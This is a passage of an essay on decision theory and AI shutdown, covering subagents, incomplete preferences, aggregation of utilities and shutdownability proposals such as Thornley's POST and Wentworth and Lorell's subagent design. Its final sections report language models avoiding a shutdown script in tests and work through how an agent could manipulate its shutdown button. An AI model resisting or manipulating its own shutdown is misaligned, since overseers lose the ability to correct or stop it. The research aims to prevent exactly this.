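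The conditions matter because honesty can leave a side with a worse deal. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers cases in which one side, after learning the other's private information, would offer terms the other was only just willing to accept. If John learned that David would accept any q below 1, he could insist on 0.99. David might therefore prefer to keep his utilities secret unless John first committed to a fair division.

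*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes what such commitments could achieve. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The second country could prevent a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So a strong country may refuse inspections and end up fighting.

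In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side instead submits a device that reads the other's device before acting. A device discloses its owner's information and carries out the agreed deal only if the other device will do the same. Otherwise it withholds the information and punishes the other side. They prove that with such devices, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient deals.

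This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the devices verify what they disclose. David could refuse to reveal how much he likes anchovy, but he couldn't report a false number, so the deal doesn't have to reward him for honesty.

Two devices could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that simulates the other side's program to see what it will do. With a small probability, their program discloses and cooperates without checking, which eventually ends the chain of simulations but makes their program slightly exploitable.

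They acknowledge that the method requires more transparency and stronger commitments than human institutions or AI systems could then provide. A program that shares its code might also reveal its private information. To prevent this, they suggest letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic tools for making commitments bring their own security risks. Even with perfect commitment tools, the two sides would have to agree which of several fair deals to carry out.

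### Keeping the agreement

Suppose John and David agree to make both swaps in the sweetening tree, from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, which would leave each of them better off by 1. But David likes anchovy best of the three. If he breaks his promise after the first swap and vetoes the second, he gets 3 instead of 2, and John gets 1. John can foresee this, so he keeps the mushroom pizza unless something will hold David to his word.

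David would therefore benefit from being unable to break his promise. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example with the same structure. Both players prefer the same branch, but a cautious first player will choose it only if the second player commits to a particular reply. The second player gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by making that commitment truthfully.

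Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side takes a first step that leaves it worse off, and the other then uses its stronger position to demand better terms. Renegotiating doesn't necessarily solve it. Suppose the friends can pay each other, and a dollar is worth 1 to each of them. Once they have the anchovy, swapping it for pepperoni would give John 2 more and David 1 less, a net gain of 1. If they split this gain equally, John pays David $1.50 and ends up with 1.5, which is less than the 2 he started with, so he still refuses the first swap.

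But David could pay John more than 50 cents before the first swap, and then John would agree even if he expected the later bargaining. Enforcement matters most when subagents can't pay each other as they go along.

Once a contract is binding, the friends won't agree to cancel it. In the case with uneven offers, if David's coin lands heads, both friends have given up their vetoes, and David would want his veto back. If it lands tails, only John has given up his veto, and he would want it back. Either change would leave the other friend worse off, so he would refuse. The danger is that one of them breaks the contract on his own.

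Repeated dinners can replace an enforcer. Suppose David gains 1 by breaking his promise, but John then never trusts him again, so David loses 1 at every later dinner. If each dinner is followed by another with probability r, David expects r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r) further dinners, so he does at least as well by keeping his word if r is 1/2 or more. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) notes that unrestricted commitment allows a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes, and finds that this is no longer true when the players cannot commit and the game is not repeated.

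### Bargaining with one's later self

A person who plans to save money or stop smoking faces a similar problem. Her present self makes the sacrifice, and a later self can undo it. In essays from the late 1970s onwards, Schelling described people who put the alarm clock out of reach or ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. He treated such a person as two selves who take turns in command and so can't negotiate face to face. The law is little help, since a person who makes a promise to herself can also release herself from it. The earlier self therefore has to act first and make some of the later self's options harder to reach.

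Ainslie argued that successive selves can still reach something like an agreement. Suppose the person who planned to wait for $30, but chose $20 once it was available immediately, will face this choice eight times, once a month, and expects to make the same decision every time. By the same formula, always waiting is worth 54.9 to her now and always taking the $20 is worth 54.4, so she waits.

| Choice | Take the $20 | Wait for the $30 |
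|---|---|---|
| This month only | 20 | 15 |
| This month and the next seven | 54.4 | 54.9 |

Ainslie calls a policy of this kind a personal rule. It works only if she treats today's choice as evidence of what she will do in future. If she makes an exception today, she has less reason to believe she will wait next month, and less reason to wait now. This resembles David's position at repeated dinners, where breaking one promise destroys the trust that makes later deals possible. The rule is fragile, because she can always tell herself that today is a special case.

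Bargaining with a later self is harder than the bargaining between John and David, because the two friends are present at the same time and a third person could enforce their contract. The later self also has private information, since nobody can be sure how tempting a cigarette will be next month. But this conflict doesn't involve a gap, so it shows only how agreements within one person can fail.

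### When the agent needs no bargain

The parts of one agent may have advantages over two people in making and keeping a contract. Suppose a program stores John's and David's utilities as two columns in one file, and separate code makes the choices. That code can read both columns, so neither part can exaggerate its preferences. It also carries out every swap, so it can enforce a contract. If it deletes David's veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, nothing in David's column can restore the veto.

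The agent as a whole may also have less reason than David to break the contract. As Thornley argued about resolute choice, an agent with gaps in its preferences can stick to its plan without acting against what it wants.

These advantages depend on how the agent works. If its parts are separate processes that exchange only simple signals, they may be unable to check each other's claims or enforce a deal. If the committee is only a description of the agent, something other than a contract has to change the agent's preferences.

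Selection from outside could remove the vetoes without anyone's consent. Suppose a training process rewards an agent for the sum of John's and David's utilities in the case with uneven offers. The expected total is 72/16 if both vetoes remain. Removing only John's veto raises it to 73/16, removing only David's raises it to 74/16, and removing both raises it to 75/16. The process could therefore remove one veto at a time, without compensating either friend.

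But a process that doesn't need the subagents' consent doesn't have to benefit them all. Here, John gets the whole gain. If pepperoni were worth only 1.5 to David, the same process would still remove both vetoes and leave him worse off. The agent's preferences would be more complete, but only because the process imposed a change that David would have vetoed.

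## Does a group under contract maximise one utility function?

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that efficient contracts turn a group into a single utility maximiser, but their proof only produces a ranking of options. To maximise expected utility, John and David would also need to rank lotteries, using numbers whose differences matter as well as their order. The obvious source of those numbers is their two individual utility functions.

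### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what a group's utility function must look like if it has one. He assumed that every member's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

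U = w₁ × John's utility + w₂ × David's utility

Because of the last assumption, the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on each member's expected utility from it. When we mix two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of his expected utilities from the two, and the group's utility must average in the same way. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, again apart from a constant.

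Harsanyi assumes that the group has complete preferences, so his theorem can't show that contracts will complete them. It also doesn't explain where the weights come from. In *Multiperson Utility* (2008), Manel Baucells and Lloyd Shapley allow a group's preferences to be incomplete, and ask how much agreement is needed to complete them. They assume that if two separate groups both prefer one lottery to another, so does the group that combines them. Suppose John and David agree that David's utility counts twice as much as John's, and David and Mary agree that Mary's counts three times as much as David's. Mary's must then count six times as much as John's and, apart from some degenerate cases, the group of three has complete preferences. Twenty friends would need only nineteen such agreements, provided the agreements link everyone.

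### Why an efficient contract maximises a weighted sum

A different argument starts from efficiency and doesn't assume that the group has preferences of its own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, applies it to two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every possible situation, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other.

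We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with John's expected utility on one axis and David's on the other. If the friends can choose between two policies by tossing a biased coin at the start, they can reach any point on the line segment between those policies, so the set of points they can reach is convex. We can therefore draw a line through any Pareto optimal point that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights on John's and David's expected utilities, and the policy at that point maximises the weighted sum.

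In the case with uneven offers, where each of two offers is pepperoni with probability 1/2 and mushroom or anchovy with probability 1/4 each, the friends' expected utilities in sixteenths are:

| Policy | John | David | John + 2 × David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 38 | 34 | 106 |
| Follow John's ranking | 43 | 30 | 103 |
| Follow David's ranking | 33 | 38 | 109 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 41 | 34 | 109 |
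| John gives his up, David tosses a coin | 39 | 35 | 109 |

The randomised contract maximises the sum of the friends' utilities with David's counted twice. With these weights, mushroom scores 4, while pepperoni and anchovy each score 7, so the friends should never keep mushroom when they could have one of the others, but it doesn't matter which they get. With equal weights, mushroom scores 3, pepperoni 5 and anchovy 4, so the friends should give up both vetoes completely, as they did when the offers were equally likely.

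The scale of each friend's utilities is arbitrary, so the two-to-one ratio of their weights doesn't mean that the contract favours David. If we doubled all of John's utilities, we would have to halve his weight to describe the same contract.

Because pepperoni and anchovy tie, the utility function John and David jointly maximise also doesn't determine how often David should give up his veto. The two argued about this, but every answer, from never to always, gives the same total of 109. So even where the theorem applies, the friends' behaviour depends on both the function and the bargain they struck about ties.

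### One plan is easier to fit than many

Under the theorem, each efficient policy fits *some* set of weights, but the weights may differ between policies. Suppose John and David eat at two restaurants. At the first, they start with cheese and get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They sign the usual contract, which requires them to swap mushroom for anchovy. At the second, they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, with a 1/4 chance of then being able to exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. That gamble would be worse for John, so they make no deal and keep the mushroom.

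Each of these choices is efficient at its own restaurant, but no utility function fits both. If anchovy has higher utility than mushroom, as the contract at the first restaurant requires, then a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni must also have higher expected utility than mushroom.

The friends could do better with one contract for both restaurants. Suppose they sign it before they know where they will eat, and each restaurant is equally likely. At the first, they will follow John's ranking. At the second, they will swap the mushroom with probability 1/3, and take pepperoni if they can.

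| | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|
| A separate contract at each restaurant | 2.11 | 1.61 |
| One contract for both restaurants | 2.14 | 1.68 |

Each friend gains more at one restaurant than he loses at the other. John gains 0.22 at the first and loses 0.17 at the second, while David loses 0.44 at the first and gains 0.58 at the second. The new contract fits a single utility function that gives John's utility a weight of 7 and David's a weight of 2. With these weights, mushroom scores 16, pepperoni 25 and anchovy 13. The gamble at the second restaurant is worth ¾ × 13 + ¼ × 25 = 16, the same as keeping the mushroom.

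So Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is partly right. A group that makes a separate deal in each situation can behave in ways that no utility function describes, but when it does, it misses gains that a wider contract would capture. The resulting utility function still depends on which situations the group expects to face. For example, the contract for the first restaurant alone ranked anchovy above mushroom, but the contract for both restaurants reverses that ranking.

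### Could an observer tell the difference?

Similar reasoning helps with a disagreement about Thornley's Caprice Rule. Gillen thought an agent following the rule was "behaviorally indistinguishable" from one with complete preferences, because it picks an undominated plan at the start and sticks to it. Thornley denied this and gave a counterexample. In pizza terms, an agent trades mushroom for anchovy, trades the anchovy back for mushroom, and then refuses to trade the mushroom for caper, which it prefers to anchovy. Gillen replied that an agent that likes mushroom best could do the same, because nothing forbids it from taking a roundabout route to what it wants.

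Gillen's test was whether a utility maximiser with the same beliefs could have produced one observed sequence of actions. This test is very easy to pass, because we can give whichever pizza the agent ends up with a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Even an agent with circular preferences would pass if it made a plan and stuck to it.

Thornley was considering what an agent would choose from different menus. It might always choose pepperoni over mushroom, but choose at random between pepperoni and anchovy and between mushroom and anchovy. A maximiser that randomises only between equally good options can't do this, since all three pizzas would need the same utility. Someone who offered the agent each menu many times would see the difference.

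But this pattern is wasteful if the agent faces the menus as part of one plan. Suppose John and David will choose between mushroom and anchovy tonight and between pepperoni and anchovy tomorrow, and that each friend adds up his utilities from the two dinners:

| Tonight | Tomorrow | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | 5 | 3 |
| Mushroom | Anchovy | 3 | 4 |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | 4 | 5 |
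| Anchovy | Anchovy | 2 | 6 |

If they toss a coin each evening, they have a 1/4 chance of mushroom followed by anchovy, although both would prefer anchovy followed by pepperoni. The Caprice Rule forbids the worse combination once they treat the two dinners as one choice. If they also compare randomised plans, they can't leave both menus to chance, because a coin toss between the first row and the last gives John 3.5 and David 4.5 on average, and both do better with anchovy followed by pepperoni. The same reasoning applies if they will face only one of the two menus, with each equally likely.

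Gillen is therefore close to right about choices that the agent plans together, as long as its utilities add up in this way. Thornley is right that the agent's preferences still have gaps. Three of the four rows remain permissible, and two agents with the same utility functions may pick different ones. An agent can also follow Thornley's pattern of random choices without waste if it doesn't plan for the menus together, for instance because it never expected to see one of them.

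### When the friends have different beliefs

The argument about weights assumes that the friends agree on the probabilities. If they don't, a Pareto optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, but each friend calculates his expectation from his own beliefs. This changes how the group behaves as it learns more.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

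The second policy is a bet, and no robot that keeps the same weights after seeing the cake can achieve it. Such a robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between. Critch and Russell check that even the ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 don't allow the robot to give each person an expected utility of 27.

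An efficient policy has to shift its weights instead. After each observation, the policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that this person had given to what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × the person's forecast of the event

Suppose John and David start with equal weights, and John thinks the chance of rain is 0.4 while David thinks it is 0.8. If it rains, their weights become proportional to 0.4 and 0.8, or 1/3 for John and 2/3 for David. If it stays dry, the weights become proportional to 0.6 and 0.2, or 3/4 for John and 1/4 for David.

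With two thirds of the weight on David, pepperoni and anchovy tie, so the friends may agree to have anchovy if it rains and pepperoni if it doesn't. John thinks the chance of rain is 0.4, so he expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. David thinks it is 0.8, so he expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. If they ignored the weather and had anchovy with probability 0.4, John would still expect 2.2, but David would expect only 2.4. Wentworth and Lorell suggested this kind of bet for subagents with different beliefs.

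*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) explains the formula by reducing the group's problem to that of one imaginary agent. A hidden coin flip, biased according to the starting weights, determines whether the agent lives in John's world with John's utilities or in David's world with David's. Rain is evidence that the agent is in David's world, so it updates by Bayes' rule and gives David's utilities more weight.

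In this sense, the group maximises one utility function, but that function is defined over outcomes that include the result of a coin toss that never happened. Someone watching the real friends would see them start to like anchovy more because of the weather.

The result requires the friends to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so that neither wants to change his mind on hearing what the other thinks. It also requires them to accept the outcome once one of them has lost the bet, which Critch and Russell note people may not be willing to do. If John and David never revise their daily forecasts and it rains for ten days running, David's weight becomes 1,024 times John's, and John would then have little reason to stay in the group unless something held him to the contract.

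### When one friend is more patient

Members of a group may agree about the facts but discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider such a group when it must choose one stream of benefits for everybody. They prove that any efficient way of combining the members' utilities is time-inconsistent unless one member is a dictator.

Suppose John values a benefit half as much for each month he has to wait, while David values it at 90% as much. They must choose between sharing a prize worth 10 to each of them in one month and a prize worth 14 to each in two months. With equal weights, the two prizes are worth:

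- in one month: 10 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 14
- in two months: 14 × (0.5² + 0.9²) = 14.84

So they plan to wait for the larger prize. A month later, the smaller prize is available immediately. If they again add their utilities with equal weights, the smaller prize is worth 10 × 2 = 20 and the larger is worth 14 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 19.6, so they take the smaller one. The pair changes its mind, much like Ainslie's impatient chooser, even though each friend's own preferences are consistent over time.

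In laboratory experiments, Jackson and Yariv found that three quarters of the people choosing for a group showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

A binding contract removes the inconsistency because the friends then keep to the sum they calculated on the day they signed. A month later, keeping to that sum is the same as giving John a weight of 0.5 and David a weight of 0.9. David, the more patient friend, gains influence over time, just as the better forecaster does. The contract has a single utility function as seen from the day of signing, but no constant discount rate fits it.

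### Does the group have to obey independence?

An expected-utility maximiser obeys the independence condition, so it can't prefer a gamble to every one of the gamble's possible results. Groups sometimes seem to have good reason to do that. Two people who want different things may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give either of them what he wants. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, revived it in 2022 in a series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality. The agents he defends maximise something like the product of their members' utilities, as in Nash's bargaining rule, and sometimes strictly prefer to randomise.

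Suppose a restaurant has only mushroom and anchovy pizza, and John and David choose by multiplying their expected utilities. Mushroom gives John 2 and David 1, for a product of 2. Anchovy gives John 1 and David 3, for a product of 3. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of anchovy and a 1/4 chance of mushroom gives John 1.25 and David 2.5, for a product of 3.125. The pair therefore prefers the lottery to either pizza, which violates independence.

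The argument from efficiency still holds, since the lottery is Pareto optimal and maximises the sum in which John's utility counts twice. But mushroom and anchovy both score 5 on that sum, so a group that really maximised it would be just as happy with either pizza as with the lottery. The friends chose the lottery because they prefer a fair division of chances, and the weighted sum doesn't represent that preference.

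Such a group also has to stick to its plan. Suppose the lottery picks anchovy. If the friends apply the product rule again, a new lottery beats the anchovy pizza, and they could keep drawing lots indefinitely. They avoid this if they treat the first draw as final because of the chance John had before it. Gillen suspected that this is why independence is special, since the money pump against it works on an agent that reconsiders after learning something new.

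Another reader of *Why Not Subagents?* asked whether the commitments that restore completeness also undermine independence. Wentworth answered that he hadn't looked into independence much and didn't know. The reader's worry seems justified. Contracts give groups a reason to act on one plan, and a group that can commit to a plan loses nothing by violating independence when choosing it. Efficiency by itself therefore ensures that some expected-utility maximiser could have adopted the same plan, but not that the group has such a maximiser's preferences.

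### Do markets have a utility function?

Wentworth and Soares disagreed about markets partly because they had different options in mind. Wentworth argued that a market's trades depend on who is rich, and he was describing those trades in terms of total quantities of peppers and mushrooms. Soares thought nobody should have expected a market to have stable preferences over those totals. The market's preferences are about who gets what, so "Alice gains a pepper" and "Bob gains a pepper" are different outcomes.

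The efficiency argument supports Soares. If traders share beliefs and can make any contract, their joint plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and this sum is a function of who gets what. When Wentworth objected that utilities have no common scale, Soares replied that one needs more information than the utility functions contain, such as what each trader considers fair. That information fixes the weights in Harsanyi's weighted sum.

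Economists knew a version of this result well before the dialogue. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities if their preferences are well-behaved. George Constantinides showed in 1982 that when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, prices are the same as if one representative agent maximised such a sum. The weights depend on how wealth is distributed.

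Suppose Alice spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. This is how they behave if their utilities are

Alice: ⅔ ln(peppers) + ⅓ ln(mushrooms)

Bob: ⅓ ln(peppers) + ⅔ ln(mushrooms)

For utilities of this form, each trader's weight equals their share of the wealth. If Alice's share is s, the representative agent spends a fraction (1 + s)/3 on peppers. With equal total quantities of the two goods, a mushroom trades for two thirds of a pepper when Alice owns 80% of the wealth, and for one and a half peppers when she owns 20%. Traders would therefore give up a mushroom for a pepper in the first case but not in the second.

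Each market has a representative agent, but the agents differ. If Alice and Bob have insured each other against everything that could change their shares, the weights stay fixed and one utility function always describes the market. Without that insurance, a bad harvest for Alice can change the weights and therefore the market's utility function. This fits Wentworth's guess that the missing contracts would look like insurance.

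Many economists nonetheless say that representative agents do not exist, usually because they define the term more strictly. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, recount William Gorman's results from 1953 and 1961 on when a single demand function works for every distribution of income. It does so only if everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way, which Alice and Bob don't.

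Jackson and Yariv ask a different question. Economists often give the representative agent the same kind of utility function as the people it stands for, with its own value for some personal characteristic a, such as aversion to risk. If V(x, a) is the utility that a person with characteristic a gets from x, the representative agent's characteristic ā must satisfy

λ₁V(x₁, a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ, aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, ā)

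for every way of dividing goods among the n people, where the λs are weights that add up to 1. They prove that this is possible only if utility is linear in the goods, and the characteristic does no more than add a constant. A person with linear utility doesn't mind risk at all, and economists almost never assume that.

A representative agent may not have constant relative risk aversion even when everyone in the group does. Relative risk aversion is a standard measure of how much someone dislikes gambles over a given fraction of their wealth. The problem is easiest to see when everyone receives the same reward x. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8. A representative agent who weights them equally has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when x is 1, but only about 0.24 when x is 100.

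This theorem doesn't contradict *Why Not Subagents?*, because the weighted sum in the example is still a utility function, though it belongs to a different family from the members' own. One reader of the post had searched the economics literature with a colleague and found no proof that markets in general lack a coherent utility function. But the theorem shows that a group's utility function need not resemble its members', even when their preferences are simple and familiar.

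For real markets, Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends mainly on whether the traders can write the necessary contracts. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, and attributed this to the limits of their members.

### Recent theories of composite agents

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) replace maximisers with agents that act at random. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent brings about each outcome with the probability it assigns to that outcome, and its utility for the outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose the logarithm because standard neural network training rewards high log probabilities.

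To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂

The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of the agents' log utilities, so Harsanyi's formula appears again. But here the outcome with the highest total is only the most likely one, and the group may choose another.

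A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose John and David assign these probabilities, and have equal weights:

| Pizza | John | David | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 80% | 80% | 90.2% |
| Mushroom | 19% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Anchovy | 1% | 19% | 4.9% |

Combining the distributions mostly removes the pizzas that one friend rarely chooses and makes sausage more likely. Each friend's expected log utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51.

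Lee and colleagues prove that members can't all gain when there are only two outcomes. If John gives sausage a 90% probability and David gives it 70%, the group's probability lies in between. David gains, because sausage is his favourite too and he now gets it more often, but John loses. They also prove that members can't all gain if the group averages their probabilities, which amounts to picking one of them at random to decide. Even with the product rule and three or more outcomes, some sets of agents have no positive weights that benefit everybody.

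It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from cooperation. By this measure, John would do even better on his own by always choosing sausage, which would raise his expected utility to −0.22. The group helps him partly because it makes him more decisive. In John and David's pizza contract, by contrast, each was already choosing as well as his vetoes allowed and needed a concession from the other to do better.

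The theory partly explains how committees within committees behave. If we replace one member with subagents that combine to give the same distribution, the group's behaviour doesn't change. But a member can gain from joining the group while one of its own subagents loses. If that subagent has a veto, it may block a contract that benefits the member as a whole.

They derive a similar warning about weights in language models. Suppose a developer gives more weight to a friendly persona, but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged and takes no weight from personas that agree with the friendly one. Some opposed persona must then gain weight to compensate. Ngo has also argued for a broader approach called coalitional agency, which treats agents as coalitions of smaller agents.

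As with Wentworth's committee, the description is far from unique. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into as many different subagents as we like, and they don't claim that these correspond to identifiable parts of a network. So we can't tell from a network's behaviour at a single step how many subagents it contains, or whether it contains any.

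## Can an agent's preferences be kept incomplete?

Thornley's shutdown proposal, which brought Wentworth back to Soares's objection, depends on preferential gaps lasting. An AI system can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley proposed giving such systems a preferential gap between early and late shutdown, so that they would not give up anything to influence when shutdown happens.

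Some systems already avoid shutdown in simple tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to keep working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad doubts that the result is much evidence about catastrophes, since nothing harmful was at stake and clearer instructions have removed the behaviour in other tests.

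### Preferences between lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls a possible life of an agent a trajectory. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. He proposes training agents to meet a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
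- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The condition doesn't specify which same-length trajectories the agent should prefer. The agent could want more money in its user's bank account or, if training has gone wrong, more paperclips. Thornley hopes people could switch it off in either case.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. So his agent chooses at random in cases where John and David's veto rule would keep the current pizza.

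Indifference could not replace incomplete preferences, because a small change in payoff would break it. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between earning $100 before shutdown today and earning $500 before shutdown next week. If it could earn $501 by next week, it would prefer the later shutdown and might resist the earlier one. If it could earn only $499, it might try to bring shutdown forward. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it indifferent between every early trajectory and every late one, which is impossible if it prefers some late trajectories to others.

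A gap avoids this problem. Under POST, the gap remains however large the improvement, so even $5,000 by next week would not make the agent prefer the later shutdown. The gap therefore fits the special pattern for which Petersen proved that choices between classes of options stay open.

### When the agent can only change the odds

An agent in the real world rarely chooses its length of life directly. It can hide a shutdown button, but someone may still find the button. Most of its choices are therefore between lotteries that give some chance to each of many lengths, and POST alone does not constrain its preferences between those lotteries.

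Thornley adds further conditions, and from these and POST he derives a rule he calls Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. If lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set L of lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y when

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summing over every length l in L.

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l. An ordinary maximiser multiplies each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

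In an example of Thornley's, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or give up one unit of utility to block it:

| Action | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser would block the button. Under Neutrality+, leaving the button alone scores 1 + 3 = 4 and blocking it scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent does not block it.

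*The Shutdown Problem* (2024), an earlier version of the proposal, relied on a weaker principle called Timestep Dominance. It requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if the first is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. This is enough to protect the button in the table, but it doesn't tell us how the agent should choose between investments. One reader remarked that if he took only actions that left him better off no matter when he died, he would never go to the shops. Thornley replied that the principle doesn't forbid such trips, but agreed that the agent would need other principles too.

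Neutrality+ provides one. Suppose an investment costs 1 at the first timestep and pays 10 at each later one, and shutdown may come after one, two or three timesteps. The investment is then worth −1, 9 or 19, respectively. These values add up to 27, so the agent invests.

Neutrality+ ranks every pair of lotteries that share the same lengths, except for ties. An agent whose every action leaves some chance of each length would therefore hardly ever choose at random, and its gap would show only in its disregard for the probabilities of shutdown. For the gap to last under this rule, the agent must keep disregarding those probabilities.

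### Wentworth and Lorell's alternative

Wentworth has said that Thornley's work got him thinking about subagents as a way to make AI systems accept correction. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), he and Lorell describe an AI with two subagents, one that pursues the AI's ordinary task and one with a goal suited to shutdown. Each can veto any action, and if they disagree, the AI takes a default action.

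The task subagent plans as though the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, and the shutdown subagent plans as though someone will certainly press it, so neither sees any point in interfering with the button. Both want the AI to read the button accurately, since each expects the reading to be in its favour. The shutdown subagent would veto any attempt by the AI to build a successor that ignored the button.

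This design doesn't need gaps in the agent's preferences to last. Wentworth expects the two subagents to combine into some sort of expected-utility maximiser, as they would under a contract. He expects its probability of a button press to reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power more than the evidence. The combined agent can still change course when the button is pressed. An efficient contract shifts weight towards the subagent that forecasts better, and the task subagent assigned a press zero probability, so a press would leave all the weight with the shutdown subagent.

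Wentworth and Lorell list several problems. The natural default is to do nothing, but if that suits the shutdown subagent perfectly, it will veto everything else, so its goal must give it something to gain from action. Someone also has to design the negotiations and decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of it to the task subagent, but one reader objected that either subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything until it got one.

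Other readers worried that the AI could lose money because of its false beliefs. It would bet that the button has nothing to do with the people who press it, and anyone who knew otherwise could win those bets. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning bets against the other two. He had no good argument about whether that subagent would want to influence the button.

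Thornley asked whether the vetoes would block the kind of investment described above. A subagent certain that shutdown will come before the investment pays off expects the initial cost but no return. Wentworth answered that it depends on what the shutdown subagent values, which need not have much to do with the task. The choice of that subagent's utility function therefore matters even more, and the proposal leaves it open.

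### Would the gap last?

Even if an agent that plans ahead doesn't need a contract, it could still manipulate the button without changing the overall chance of shutdown, a difficulty raised in Wentworth's post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Similarly, John and David's contract could replace some mushroom with pepperoni while leaving the chance of anchovy unchanged.

Suppose an agent's task is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If the agent keeps running, the result is worth 10 for an easy task and 2 for a hard one. Early shutdown is worth 1 in either case. People press the button half the time. The agent could make a press less likely when the task is easy and more likely when it is hard:

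| Plan | Runs on, easy task | Runs on, hard task | Early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Manipulate it | 45% | 5% | 50% |

The average result if the agent keeps running rises from 6 to 9.2, and the result of early shutdown stays at 1. Even if the manipulation lowers utility by one unit in every case, the plan scores 8.2 + 0 = 8.2 under Neutrality+, compared with 6 + 1 = 7 for leaving the button alone.

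If the agent already knows that the task is easy, it has no reason to manipulate the button, because leaving the button alone scores 10 + 1 = 11 and manipulating it scores 9 + 0 = 9. The same holds for a hard task, where the scores are 3 and 1. So the agent would manipulate the button only if it committed to doing so before it knew which task it had. Sticking to a plan protects an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps, but here it would also make the agent carry out a plan to interfere with its own shutdown.

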